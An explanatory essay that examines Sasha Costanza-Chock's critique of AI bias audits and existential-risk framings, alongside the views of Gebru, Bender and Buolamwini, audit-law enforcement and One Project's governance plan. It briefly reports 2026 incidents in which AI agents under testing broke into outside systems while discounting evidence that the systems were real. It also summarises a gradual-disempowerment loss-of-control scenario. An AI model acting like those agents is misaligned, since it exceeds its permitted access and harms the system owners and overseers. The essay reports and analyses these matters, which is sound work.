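# Sasha Costanza-Chock's criticism of mainstream and existential AI risk framings

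## Who is Sasha Costanza-Chock, and how does design justice lead them to see AI risk?

Sasha Costanza-Chock is an American scholar of communication and design, best known for the book *Design Justice* (2020). Their first book, published in 2014, was about the media of the immigrant rights movement in the United States. They taught civic media at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later held a tenured post at Northeastern University, and led research at the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to document harm from AI systems. The programme of the Socialism 2026 conference lists them as Head of Research & Sensemaking at One Project, a nonprofit that works on new forms of economy and government.

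Costanza-Chock's writing is relevant to a dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, which are both research fields and movements. AI safety aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Much of its work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The gravest harm it considers is existential, meaning that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. AI ethics addresses discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and other harms of AI in use. Costanza-Chock belongs with AI ethics, though they come to it from design and social movements rather than computer science.

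Costanza-Chock's approach, design justice, is to examine who benefits from a design, whom it harms and who takes part in making it, and to put the people harmed in the lead. Costanza-Chock did not invent it alone. In HASTAC's *Collaborative Book Review* (2022), an interview about the book, they credit the Design Justice Network's principles to the group that drew them up. They told the Berkman Klein Center, in *Designing AI Justice* (2019), that design justice "goes beyond fairness" because it aims to transform or overturn systems of oppression that technology otherwise keeps reproducing.

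### A scanner that works as designed

*Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (Costanza-Chock, 2018) begins in a security line at Detroit airport in June 2017. Ahead of Costanza-Chock is a millimetre wave scanner, which maps the contours of a traveller's body. When someone steps in, the operator must choose "male" or "female" on a screen. The software then highlights in yellow any region of the body that departs from a statistical norm for that sex.

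Costanza-Chock is a nonbinary trans femme person, so the software highlights their groin if the operator chooses "female" and their chest if the operator chooses "male". Either choice leads to a search by hand, for which the traveller must again be classified as male or female, because the protocol matches the officer's gender to the traveller's. On that day a male officer said he would do the search and strode over. A female colleague stopped him, asked Costanza-Chock what they preferred, and carried out the search in front of the queue.

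Every part of this sequence worked as designed. The interface offers two options, the data describe two kinds of body, the model treats distance from the norm as a sign of danger, and the procedure provides two kinds of officer. Repairing one part would leave the rest in place. A third button would achieve little while the database held only two norms, and even with a richer database, some travellers would still be sent to an officer of one of the two kinds. The harm also does not require a powerful machine, since the scanner only matches shapes. By the definition above, it is even an aligned system because it does what its makers and operators want, but design justice is also concerned with whose wants a system serves.

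This is one traveller's account, and Costanza-Chock gives no alarm rates for trans travellers or anyone else, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how often it operates. They also count themselves among the luckier people affected. As a white US citizen affiliated with MIT, they expected embarrassment, while for other travellers a search can lead to detention or deportation.

### Why race alone or gender alone is not enough

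To explain the scanner, Costanza-Chock borrows the term "matrix of domination" from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who used it for race, class, gender and other systems of oppression working together. Collins held that people experience the matrix at three levels, and Costanza-Chock examines AI at each. Their example at the personal level is a sign-up form with two genders. At the community level, they cite Facebook's moderation rules, which by Costanza-Chock's account protected white men as a category but not Black children. At the institutional level, they cite the US Department of Homeland Security, which sought bids for software that would use social media profiles to predict which immigrants would be good or bad. After protests, the department said the task was beyond present-day capabilities and announced that it would hire people for 180 positions to monitor profiles by hand.

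Costanza-Chock says that visa allocation "has always been an algorithm", one that power holders designed around their own priorities. If that is right, the software's capabilities matter less than the purpose of the institution running it, and forecasting what machines will soon be able to do does little to predict who will get hurt.

Intersectionality is the closely related idea that discrimination on two grounds at once can injure people in a way that neither ground reveals by itself. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, developed it from lawsuits, the first of them against General Motors. The company hired no Black women before 1964. When it later cut jobs by seniority in a recession, every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost hers. Five Black women sued. The court saw no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired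 women, all of them white, in the years before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race suit against the company. They replied that theirs was a claim about race and sex together, and the court refused to let them combine the two into a "super-remedy". (Costanza-Chock's summary differs slightly: in their version the court found too little evidence of discrimination against Black people in general. The point survives the difference.)

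In a second case Crenshaw discusses, a Black woman at Hughes Helicopters alleged discrimination in promotions, but the court would not let her represent all women or all Black employees. She could therefore use only statistics on Black women, who held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs. The group was so small that she could hardly have proved anything with those statistics.

Costanza-Chock applies this argument to the algorithmic audit, a structured test of whether an automated system works as claimed and whom it harms. They wrote that most audits at the time looked for unequal error rates along a single variable, such as race or gender, and called this an important advance but not enough to ensure fairness. Their example was a test of commercial face-analysis software, which they cited without its figures, although the figures support the argument better than the essay does.

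For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They graded each face on dermatologists' six-point scale of skin type, counting the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through three products that guess a person's gender from the face. The table shows the percentage of each group that the software got wrong.

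| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| All men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

An audit of Microsoft's product by gender alone would report errors on 10.7% of women. That figure averages an error rate of 20.8% for darker-skinned women and 1.7% for lighter-skinned women, so almost no woman in the sample faced a risk near 10.7%. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the photographs and lighter-skinned women 23.3%, which gives a weighted average of (21.3 × 20.8 + 23.3 × 1.7) / 44.6, or about 10.8%, matching the published figure apart from rounding.

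The average error rate also depends on the mix of faces. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the subjects and lighter-skinned women were 20.2%. If Microsoft's software had the same error rate for each group on that mix, its average error rate for women would drop to about 5%.

Adding up the results of two separate audits does not recover the missing information either. Microsoft's error rate was 1.7 points higher for lighter-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and 6.0 points higher for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned men. Adding these differences predicts an error rate of 7.7% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 20.8%. For Face++, the same method predicts 5.9%, but the actual rate was 34.5%. An audit of Face++ by skin type alone would also wrongly suggest a general problem with darker skin, when its error rate was lowest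 for darker-skinned men.

Single-variable audits would still have detected bias here, since every product did worse on women than on men and worse on darker than on lighter faces, but they would have understated the bias and misjudged where it was concentrated. Buolamwini and Gebru tested only gender classification and left the identification of individuals to later work, although Costanza-Chock's essay cites them as showing bias in facial recognition. They also used the labels male and female because the products did. They called this view of gender reductionist, and it left their results with no category for a nonbinary traveller like Costanza-Chock.

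Costanza-Chock criticizes mainstream approaches to AI risk because companies and researchers who check for bias tend to check one trait at a time, using categories they inherited, and so miss people who face several disadvantages at once.

### Erasure by Singularity or by routine

Their criticism of existential framings is much shorter, taking up only part of one sentence. Some of its wording reflects the occasion, an essay competition that the MIT Media Lab and MIT Press held in response to "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto by Joi Ito, then the lab's director. MIT News reported in *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future* that Costanza-Chock's essay was one of ten winners from more than 260 entrants, and that each winner earned $10,000.

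Ito criticized the idea of the Singularity, the supposed moment when AI, growing exponentially, overtakes human beings and makes everything they have done insignificant. In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, where he reposted the manifesto, he calls this belief a religion of Silicon Valley. He objects that growth which will eventually level off looks exponential at first, and suggests that corporations are arguably a super-intelligence already, since they outlive their members and exceed the sum of their parts. Costanza-Chock shares his dislike of profit as the driver of AI but warns against blaming capitalism alone, and uses the matrix of domination to explain why.

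In this sentence, Costanza-Chock worries that AI will "erase those of us on the margins". This could happen either in "a spectacular moment of Singularity" or through the "mundane and relentless repetition of reduction" in everyday dealings with AI systems, as software forces people into its categories. Costanza-Chock calls the everyday route "far more likely".

In the essay, they assert this ranking without giving a probability or period for either route, or any reason why a loss of control over AI should be improbable. The scanner, the lawsuits and the face tests support the claim about daily life, but they have no bearing on how likely a loss of control is, because a harm that is already under way does not make a different harm less likely. The ranking also covers only likelihood, whereas the US standards agency's definition of risk, which the New York City Public Advocate adopts in *Artificially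 Inevitable* (2026), combines an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences.

"Erase" also covers two different things, a machine that has no category for someone and a catastrophe that might kill them. Ito was mostly criticizing people who look forward to the Singularity, but someone can fear losing control of AI without believing in the Singularity. Costanza-Chock returned to the subject in short posts in 2026, but this remark was all they said about it in 2018.

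### Who tests the systems, and who makes the tests count

Four years after the essay, Costanza-Chock turned from what audits measure to who performs them. They published *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) with Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability. The three listed 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit.

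The auditors were more likely to check what they could measure. More than three quarters checked a system's accuracy and its training data, while about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal. Only 7% used a standard framework. 65% said they looked at combinations of traits, as Costanza-Chock had demanded in 2018, but the researchers could not confirm this. Of 43 auditors they asked for documents, seven supplied a link to any and four supplied a link to results.

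Alex Vaughan and Frida Polli, executives of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, described the obstacles. Vaughan said that small groups yield small samples. Polli feared that correcting software for combined traits might itself break discrimination law, because a combination is not a protected class. Courts had raised much the same objections decades earlier in the cases Crenshaw studied.

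Auditors also had little power over the companies they examined. Four in five had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% could not get a commitment to fix the problems they found. Although 41% considered it critical to involve the people most at risk, only two respondents could point to documents showing they had done so.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* ends with six recommendations:

1. Require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards.
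2. Notify people when an algorithm helps decide their case.
3. Make the main findings of audits public enough for peer review.
4. Count real-world harm, with standard ways to report it.
5. Involve directly the people whom a system is most likely to harm.
6. Evaluate auditors formally, and perhaps accredit them.

Ninety-five percent of respondents supported compulsory audits, 53% for high-stakes systems only and 42% for all systems. About 82% wanted compulsory disclosure of results. Accreditation was among their lowest priorities. The survey reached people already active around audits, most of them in the United States, so their strong support for audits is unsurprising. As the researchers acknowledge, it also left out most community-led auditing, the kind most valued in design justice. The fifth recommendation was more contentious among auditors than the first four, and it reflects Costanza-Chock's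 principles at least as much as the survey results.

New York City was already preparing to try the first three on a small scale. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In December 2025 the state comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

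According to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed no AI use and posted no audit, so applicants often did not know that software had screened them. A disclosure requirement does little if violations can be detected only through the disclosures themselves. The city has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement by the responsible agency across its work.

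Legal requirements have spread piecemeal. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use in employment decisions and has banned its discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate still found enacted AI laws across the United States few and narrow. In Europe, the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act made auditing, until then a research idea, a regulatory requirement. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and investors are largely driving the resulting industry, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for including researchers and civil society. Raji had doubts about auditing itself from the start. In the same year as the survey, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that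 audits alone were unlikely to achieve accountability, and New York's experience so far supports that conclusion.

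## What has Costanza-Chock said about runaway AI, alignment and the companies?

After the auditing study, Costanza-Chock returned to existential risk. From 2023 they signed or co-wrote several texts that criticize talk of an AI catastrophe, and in autumn 2026 they posted short remarks on Bluesky. The joint texts go further than the posts, but their wording is not Costanza-Chock's alone.

### What they signed and co-wrote

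In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned of the dangers of digital intelligence. When CNN asked him about earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, he called her concerns less "existential" than his. Sixteen women and nonbinary experts responded within days, according to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023). Costanza-Chock and Gebru both signed their response, Coding Rights' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers*.

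The signatories complained that reporters and politicians listened to technology executives and overlooked people who had documented harm from AI, some of whom had gone into exile for speaking out. They said these people were overlooked because they discussed "real and present danger and not science fiction". They also disputed Hinton's use of "existential", writing that the risk is already existential for refugees who lose the right to asylum or people whom a biased system cuts off from financial services.

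Hinton used the word to mean a threat to humanity, while the signatories used it to mean a threat to everything a particular person or community has. They are right that a harm can be total for the people it reaches and leave most others untouched. But the letter, like the 2018 essay, gives no reason to think a catastrophe for humanity is unlikely, and only dismisses the idea as "science fiction".

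A year later Costanza-Chock co-wrote a report making the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk takes attention and resources from present harms. One Project had commissioned Coding Rights, a Brazilian feminist organisation, to survey groups that might build AI outside the large companies. In the report, *AI Commons*, Varon, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2024) accused Western industry leaders of promoting a story of future extinction to keep the technology in the West and away from China. They argued that this story diverts attention from daily harm to millions of people and makes room for autonomous weapons. They saw the industry's public letters on existential risk, and the meetings with politicians that followed, as signs of coordinated lobbying for rules that would leave the companies' monopolies intact.

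Varon, Costanza-Chock and Gebru then condensed the argument for the G20 governments in *Fostering a Federated AI Commons ecosystem*. In the version that T20 Brasil published, they wrote that large technology companies "evade accountability" by promoting the idea that AI threatens humanity and that the West must therefore build it before China does. They argued that speculation about a distant apocalypse distracts from the harms these companies are causing while posing as saviours. Their examples include a woman arrested while eight months pregnant after a false face match, software that misgenders trans people, and the Israeli army's use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza.

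No other text with Costanza-Chock's name on it puts the distraction argument so plainly, but the evidence for it is thin. The three cite the open letter of May 2023, which all of them had signed, for their account of the industry's motives. That letter does not mention China and has no evidence about lobbying. The survey behind *AI Commons* could not provide that evidence either, because it was desk research on what 234 organisations do. The headlines in the G20 brief show that the harms are real, but the distraction argument also needs evidence that those harms got less attention because extinction got more.

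### Four posts from the autumn of 2026

The posts come from Costanza-Chock's Bluesky account, schock.cc. Their dates are approximate because they are counted back from a profile that the aggregator AI Weekly displayed on 28 November 2026.

| Approximate date | What Costanza-Chock posted |
|---|---|
| September | Technical alignment would not prevent ecological destruction if growth-seeking firms run the AI, so people should work on "economic alignment". |
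| Late September | AI labs ignore the investigative powers that public agencies already have. |
| Early October | A joke: companies recast their own poor security as the work of rogue, powerful agents. |
| Late October | Enforcing today's law is essential to preventing worse violations later. |

Costanza-Chock uses the phrase "economic alignment" to mean making the firms and markets that run AI serve people and the environment. They also shared a post about an interview Gebru gave to WIRED, though sharing a post is weaker evidence of someone's opinion than co-writing a policy brief.

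In the four posts, Costanza-Chock expresses suspicion about motives, makes a point about whose goals AI serves and makes a prediction about law enforcement. They never call loss of control impossible, and in the September post they assume, for the sake of argument, that engineers solve technical alignment.

### Who gains from the story of rogue AI?

The joke about security depends on how companies choose to explain an incident. When an AI agent gets into a computer system it was never meant to reach, its developer has an obvious reason to stress how capable the agent is, which makes the product look good, rather than admit to weak containment, which could lead to a lawsuit.

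But both accounts can be true of the same incident. In the agent break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the company had misconfigured its tests, and the models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Better security would have stopped the break-ins, but a weaker or more cautious model would probably not have carried them out, even with the same misconfiguration.

*AI Commons* complicates the idea that companies profit from frightening people. In discussing corporate responsibility programmes, Varon and colleagues observed that a firm finds it easier to sell "good" technology than technology that appears to threaten jobs, creativity or human life. By that reasoning, companies ought to play down the risk of extinction. The G20 brief suggests that a firm can still gain from a danger if it presents itself as the rescuer. But if both warnings and reassurance serve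 the company, nobody can tell from its public statements alone whether the theory is right. A better test would compare what a company tells the public with what it asks of legislators in private.

The T20 Brasil brief has firmer evidence that exaggerating a system's power can affect investment. Meta announced a single model for translating 200 languages, 54 of them African. Researchers cited in the brief found flaws in the model's data and output for Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi. Ghana NLP and Lesan, two small organisations working on those languages, did better. Potential investors nevertheless assumed that Meta had made such organisations obsolete, and put less money into them. This was ordinary hype and did not involve claims about rogue AI, but stories about unstoppable AI could plausibly influence investors in the same way.

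The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, half a century before OpenAI existed, so the companies did not invent the idea of runaway AI. A firm's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but not to think it false. For example, oil companies profit from saying that the world needs energy, which is true.

### Whose goals would an aligned system serve?

The September post has the strongest argument of the four, and part of it is true by definition, since an aligned system serves whatever goals its developers or users have. The Detroit scanner was aligned in this sense. If the developer is a mining company that wants to extract more ore each year, a better-aligned system will help it do so more efficiently.

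The ecological part is an empirical claim that goes back at least to 2024, when Varon and colleagues told the G20 that the planet cannot survive the infinite growth of an extractive industry. They cited the power and water that data centres use, and mineral extraction that displaces Indigenous people who protect forests. Whether aligned AI under present ownership would end in ecological destruction depends on factors the post leaves out, such as carbon prices, planning law and how much AI does to make energy cleaner. The post supports the weaker claim that technical alignment by itself does nothing to prevent that destruction.

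Some AI safety researchers have reached a similar conclusion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described how humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power, even if each system does what its owner asks. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, firms and governments need people less and have less reason to treat them well. Any firm or state that holds back from using AI loses ground to its competitors. Changes in one area also speed up changes in another, for instance when companies that no longer depend on human labour use their wealth to shape the law.

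Kulveit and colleagues show how a slow process of everyday decisions could also end in catastrophe for everyone, which is an existential risk in the full sense. The spectacular and mundane routes in Costanza-Chock's 2018 essay are therefore less separate than they seemed there. In a 2026 paper, O'Neill and colleagues likewise treat alignment as an economic problem.

The two sides still differ over who loses. Costanza-Chock sees AI as extending the domination that some people already exercise over others, so the important question is who dominates whom. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans in general will lose influence, eventually including the companies' owners. Transferring control of AI from shareholders to the public might seem enough to someone who accepts only Costanza-Chock's account. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the public could lose control too, because public agencies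 also compete and would be tempted to hand decisions to machines.

Economic alignment also needs technical alignment. If a citizens' assembly instructed an AI system to restore a river, the instruction would accomplish little unless the system reliably followed it. In the September post, Costanza-Chock asks people to work on economic alignment but, at least as AI Weekly records it, does not say whether this work should add to technical work or replace it.

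Researchers close to Costanza-Chock's field have made the economic argument at greater length. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* (June 2026), the technology scholar danah boyd announced a paper with three colleagues that treats AI mainly as a political and economic project, with the technical systems as one part of it.

### One Project's plan for public control

Costanza-Chock's employer, One Project, has a detailed proposal for changing whose goals AI serves, called *How to Make AI Serve the Public*. Its wording should not be credited to Costanza-Chock, though it could be read as a longer version of the September post. One Project names no author, and the page ends with a biography of its co-founder Justin Rosenstein, who also co-founded the software company Asana. One Project's *AI Needs Democratic Governance. Here's How* presents the underlying argument about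 incentives as Rosenstein's.

The overlap in substance is still large. One Project writes that the AI safety community's work on alignment "matters", but that even perfect technical alignment would leave open whose objectives a system should have. It says that AI currently serves whoever pays. It also argues that the public has a claim on AI because companies train their systems on humanity's collective writing and art. Costanza-Chock had made that argument in a March 2023 tweet, which Varon and colleagues quote.

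One Project makes four democratic claims on AI:

| Claim | How it would work | Precedent cited |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lottery and briefed by experts, set binding limits for every company | Ireland's assemblies on marriage equality and abortion |
| Incentives | Governments buy AI for public purposes, and licences oblige companies to work on public priorities | Government procurement behind the internet and GPS |
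| Wealth | The public receives a share of productivity gains from AI and decides how to spend it | Participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre; the Alaska Permanent Fund |
| Ownership | Democratic institutions hold governing stakes in large AI companies | Worker representatives on German company boards |

A new international body, the Global AI Assembly or GAIA, would carry this out. Citizens' assemblies would decide what AI is for and which risks are unacceptable, and a technical body answerable to them would turn those decisions into standards. One Project takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model. Local assemblies would settle local matters, such as whether a town accepts a data centre. Existing governments would do most of the enforcement through regulation, taxes, lawsuits and control of advanced chips, and the public's shareholdings would add pressure from inside the companies.

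One Project's precedents vary in strength. It describes the recommendations of France's citizens' convention on climate as binding, yet the French government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. It concedes that OpenAI's 2023 experiments with democratic input never became binding. Its history of American broadcasting is more useful. Congress made broadcasters trustees of the public airwaves, and decades of lobbying then made that obligation meaningless. One Project concludes that licences are not enough and the public needs ownership. However, the same lobbyists would have every reason to try to influence GAIA. Assemblies chosen by lottery have no campaign donors to please, but the experts who brief them and the officials who apply their decisions would be permanent targets.

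Alaska's fund invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. One Project offers this as proof that people will defend an institution that shares wealth with them, but the dividend also gives every resident a stake in oil. A dividend from AI could likewise give voters a reason to want more data centres, and One Project notes that public revenue would grow as AI transforms more of the economy. Public ownership of a growth-seeking industry would not satisfy the environmental half of economic alignment unless the assemblies were willing to forgo income.

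*Gradual Disempowerment* points to a further weakness in One Project's plan. One Project expects that if AI replaces most labour, governments will need a public share of AI's returns to fund anything at all. Such a government would no longer depend on its citizens' work or taxes, which is one of the conditions Kulveit and colleagues fear. They too suggest taxing AI revenue, but alongside limits on how much AI systems may decide or own. A dividend gives people income but doesn't make anyone depend on them, so in One Project's plan the voting shares and binding rules would have to provide that protection.

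One Project's position on China differs from that of Costanza-Chock's co-written work. *AI Commons*, which Costanza-Chock co-wrote, condemned the "us-vs-them" thinking that would keep AI in Western hands. GAIA's enforcement, however, would begin with a few democratic states that control the supply of advanced chips, and it could go ahead without China. One Project can reply that it wants shared rules, not an advantage in a race, but a government subject to the chip controls may not see the difference.

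### Would enforcing today's law prevent worse harm later?

The late-September and late-October posts both concern powers that governments already hold. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over documents, and it sent OpenAI such a demand in July 2023. Gebru made a similar argument in an October interview with Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, which describes the alternative to liability under existing law as "a ploy for regulatory capture".

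Some AI safety researchers have supported this part of Costanza-Chock's position. In 2023 Costanza-Chock signed a statement by the executive committee and members of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The signatories wrote that tools for a safer technological future already exist and asked policymakers to use them fully. Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji also signed, as did Roman Yampolskiy and Andrew Critch, who both work on existential risk, and David Krueger, later a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The statement covers AI "of all levels of complexity and capability" and does not mention extinction, which may be why they could all sign it.

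Enforcement could reduce later harm by deterring companies and by giving agencies practice. A company can expect to profit from breaking a rule whenever its gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. New York City found one violation of its hiring law where the state comptroller found 17. If that ratio reflected the true chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed 17 times the gain to deter a company, compared with twice the gain if the city caught half of all violations.

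The T20 Brasil paper focuses on the size of the fine (F). It argues that penalties for breaking privacy, labour or discrimination law become "a line item" in a large company's budget, and asks the G20 for fines in proportion to revenue. The late-September post is about the chance of being caught (p), because agencies that do not use their investigative powers catch few violations. On New York's figures, better detection would achieve as much as a fine more than eight times larger.

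Rosenstein's argument casts some doubt on the word "essential" in the October post. After courts ruled against social media companies over addiction, One Project wrote that the courts had punished the behaviour without solving the problem, and that the same thing would keep happening while the economic incentives stayed the same. A fine large enough to outweigh the gain does change the incentives, so the two positions can be reconciled, but only for harms that are already illegal, and much of what Costanza-Chock means by ecological destruction is legal.

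Penalties after the event also become less effective as the harm grows. A company cannot pay for damage greater than its assets, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to fine it. The G20 brief makes a better proposal for such cases than the posts do. Varon, Costanza-Chock and Gebru asked governments to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company must show that a product is harmless before deploying it, with independent auditors checking claims such as where the training data came from. They had discrimination, stolen data and environmental damage in mind, but the same rule would suit someone worried about loss of control. It would have to apply earlier than deployment, because the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were still being tested. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over one of those attacks will give some indication of how far existing law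 covers systems that haven't been deployed.

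## How far do Gebru, Bender and Buolamwini share this view?

Costanza-Chock has written with both Gebru and Buolamwini. The linguist Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, is connected to the group mainly through Gebru. All four think that talk of extinction hides harm that AI is doing now, but their reasons differ, and some depend on AI staying unreliable.

### Four texts from the spring of 2023

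In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked AI labs to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,100 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. They wrote that labs were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody could understand or reliably control, and they wanted outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules.

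The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on large language models by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The signatories cited it to support the claim that AI with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks, but the paper doesn't make that claim. Bender wrote on Twitter that nobody had built a digital mind or was building one. Popular Science quoted her concerns about language models concentrating power, reproducing oppression, polluting information and wasting energy.

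The four replied together within days. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but wrote that fearmongering and hype about imagined minds overshadowed them. They asked for rules that would make companies disclose their training data, take responsibility for the effects of their products and stop exploiting workers. They also objected that the signatories had cited a paper about the failings of language models as evidence that such models were becoming too clever.

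The open letter answering Hinton, which Costanza-Chock and Gebru both signed, came out on 8 May. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement, which Noema quotes in full. Its signatories wanted the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause or propose any specific measure, so executives could sign it without changing anything their companies did.

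### Gebru: who wants general AI, and why

Gebru attributes the extinction story to the beliefs and interests of the people who tell it. She and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual work that people do, to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

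Torres describes these movements in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically, and the Extropians of the early 1990s were the first to organise around that aim. Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Cosmists hope to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with the money they have, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future.

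Gebru and Torres began using the acronym TESCREAL for convenience while writing a paper on eugenics and AGI, because introducing the philosopher Nick Bostrom meant listing half a dozen affiliations. Torres argues that early twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism when they moved from trying to improve humanity through breeding to trying to surpass it. Gebru had expected a loose resemblance between eugenics and the AGI movement, but concluded that the link was direct after reading Ben Goertzel, co-author of a 2007 book on AGI, who hoped to create post-human beings. In their account, people who want AGI and people who fear it belong to the same movement, sharing a vision of the future but disagreeing about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

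Gebru also rejects the argument that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighs every other problem because so many people could live in the future. She recalls someone making this argument to her years before ChatGPT. Bender mocks one estimate of the number of future people, 10^58. On that estimate, lowering the risk by one part in a trillion would be worth 10^46 lives, so no harm to the roughly 8 × 10^9 people alive today could outweigh it.

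But someone can reject that calculation and still fear AI. A 5% chance of AI killing everyone means 400 million expected deaths among people now living. The history of TESCREAL doesn't settle how large the danger is either, and Gebru and Torres, who wrote it, now disagree about that. In *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, Torres (2026) argues that if companies built even a "safe" superintelligence, the most likely result would be human extinction. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru says that "magical machine gods don't exist".

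In the same interview she describes the extinction story as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thinks AI companies amplified the story as they prepared to sell shares and win defence contracts, and now use it as an excuse for not selling shares. Like the theory of motive in the G20 brief, her explanation fits equally well whether the companies sell shares or not.

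Gebru was more specific in her October interview with Goodman, two days after President Trump and leading AI executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards. She said that the companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing" to escape liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Voluntary standards are at least the kind of rule one would expect if she is right.

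### Bender and Hanna: what the systems can do

Bender mainly disputes the technology's reputation for intelligence. She and Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for the February 2024 issue of Scientific American. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives stock answers to any question. They argued that the models produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason, and that readers supply the meaning. A Microsoft Research paper had claimed to find "intelligence" in the output of OpenAI's GPT-4. Hanna and Bender dismissed it as junk science and complained that people who fear extinction cite such work. They also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether GPT-4 solved problems absent from its training data, because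 OpenAI would not describe the data.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label to unify a varied research proposal and appeal to funders. Today it covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs and face matching, which suggests to buyers that one technology can do all of them. In *AI Commons*, Varon and colleagues make nearly the same point, calling AI "more of a narrative frame than a specific technology" and suggesting that people name the tool instead, such as computer vision that helps people detect cancer cells. Of everything Costanza-Chock has put their name to, this comes closest to Bender's scepticism, but it concerns vocabulary and doesn't claim any limit on what the tools might do.

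In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) respond to arguments made at Senator Bernie Sanders's May 2026 panel on the existential threat of AI. The panellist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, observed that the cleverest species at the zoo is not the one in the cages. Hanna doubted that intelligence leads one species to dominate another, and thought that caging animals has more to do with what humans want. Bender added that plenty of viruses and bacteria could wipe people out. She is right, but her example also shows that something can be deadly without understanding anything, which weakens her case for dismissing the danger from AI.

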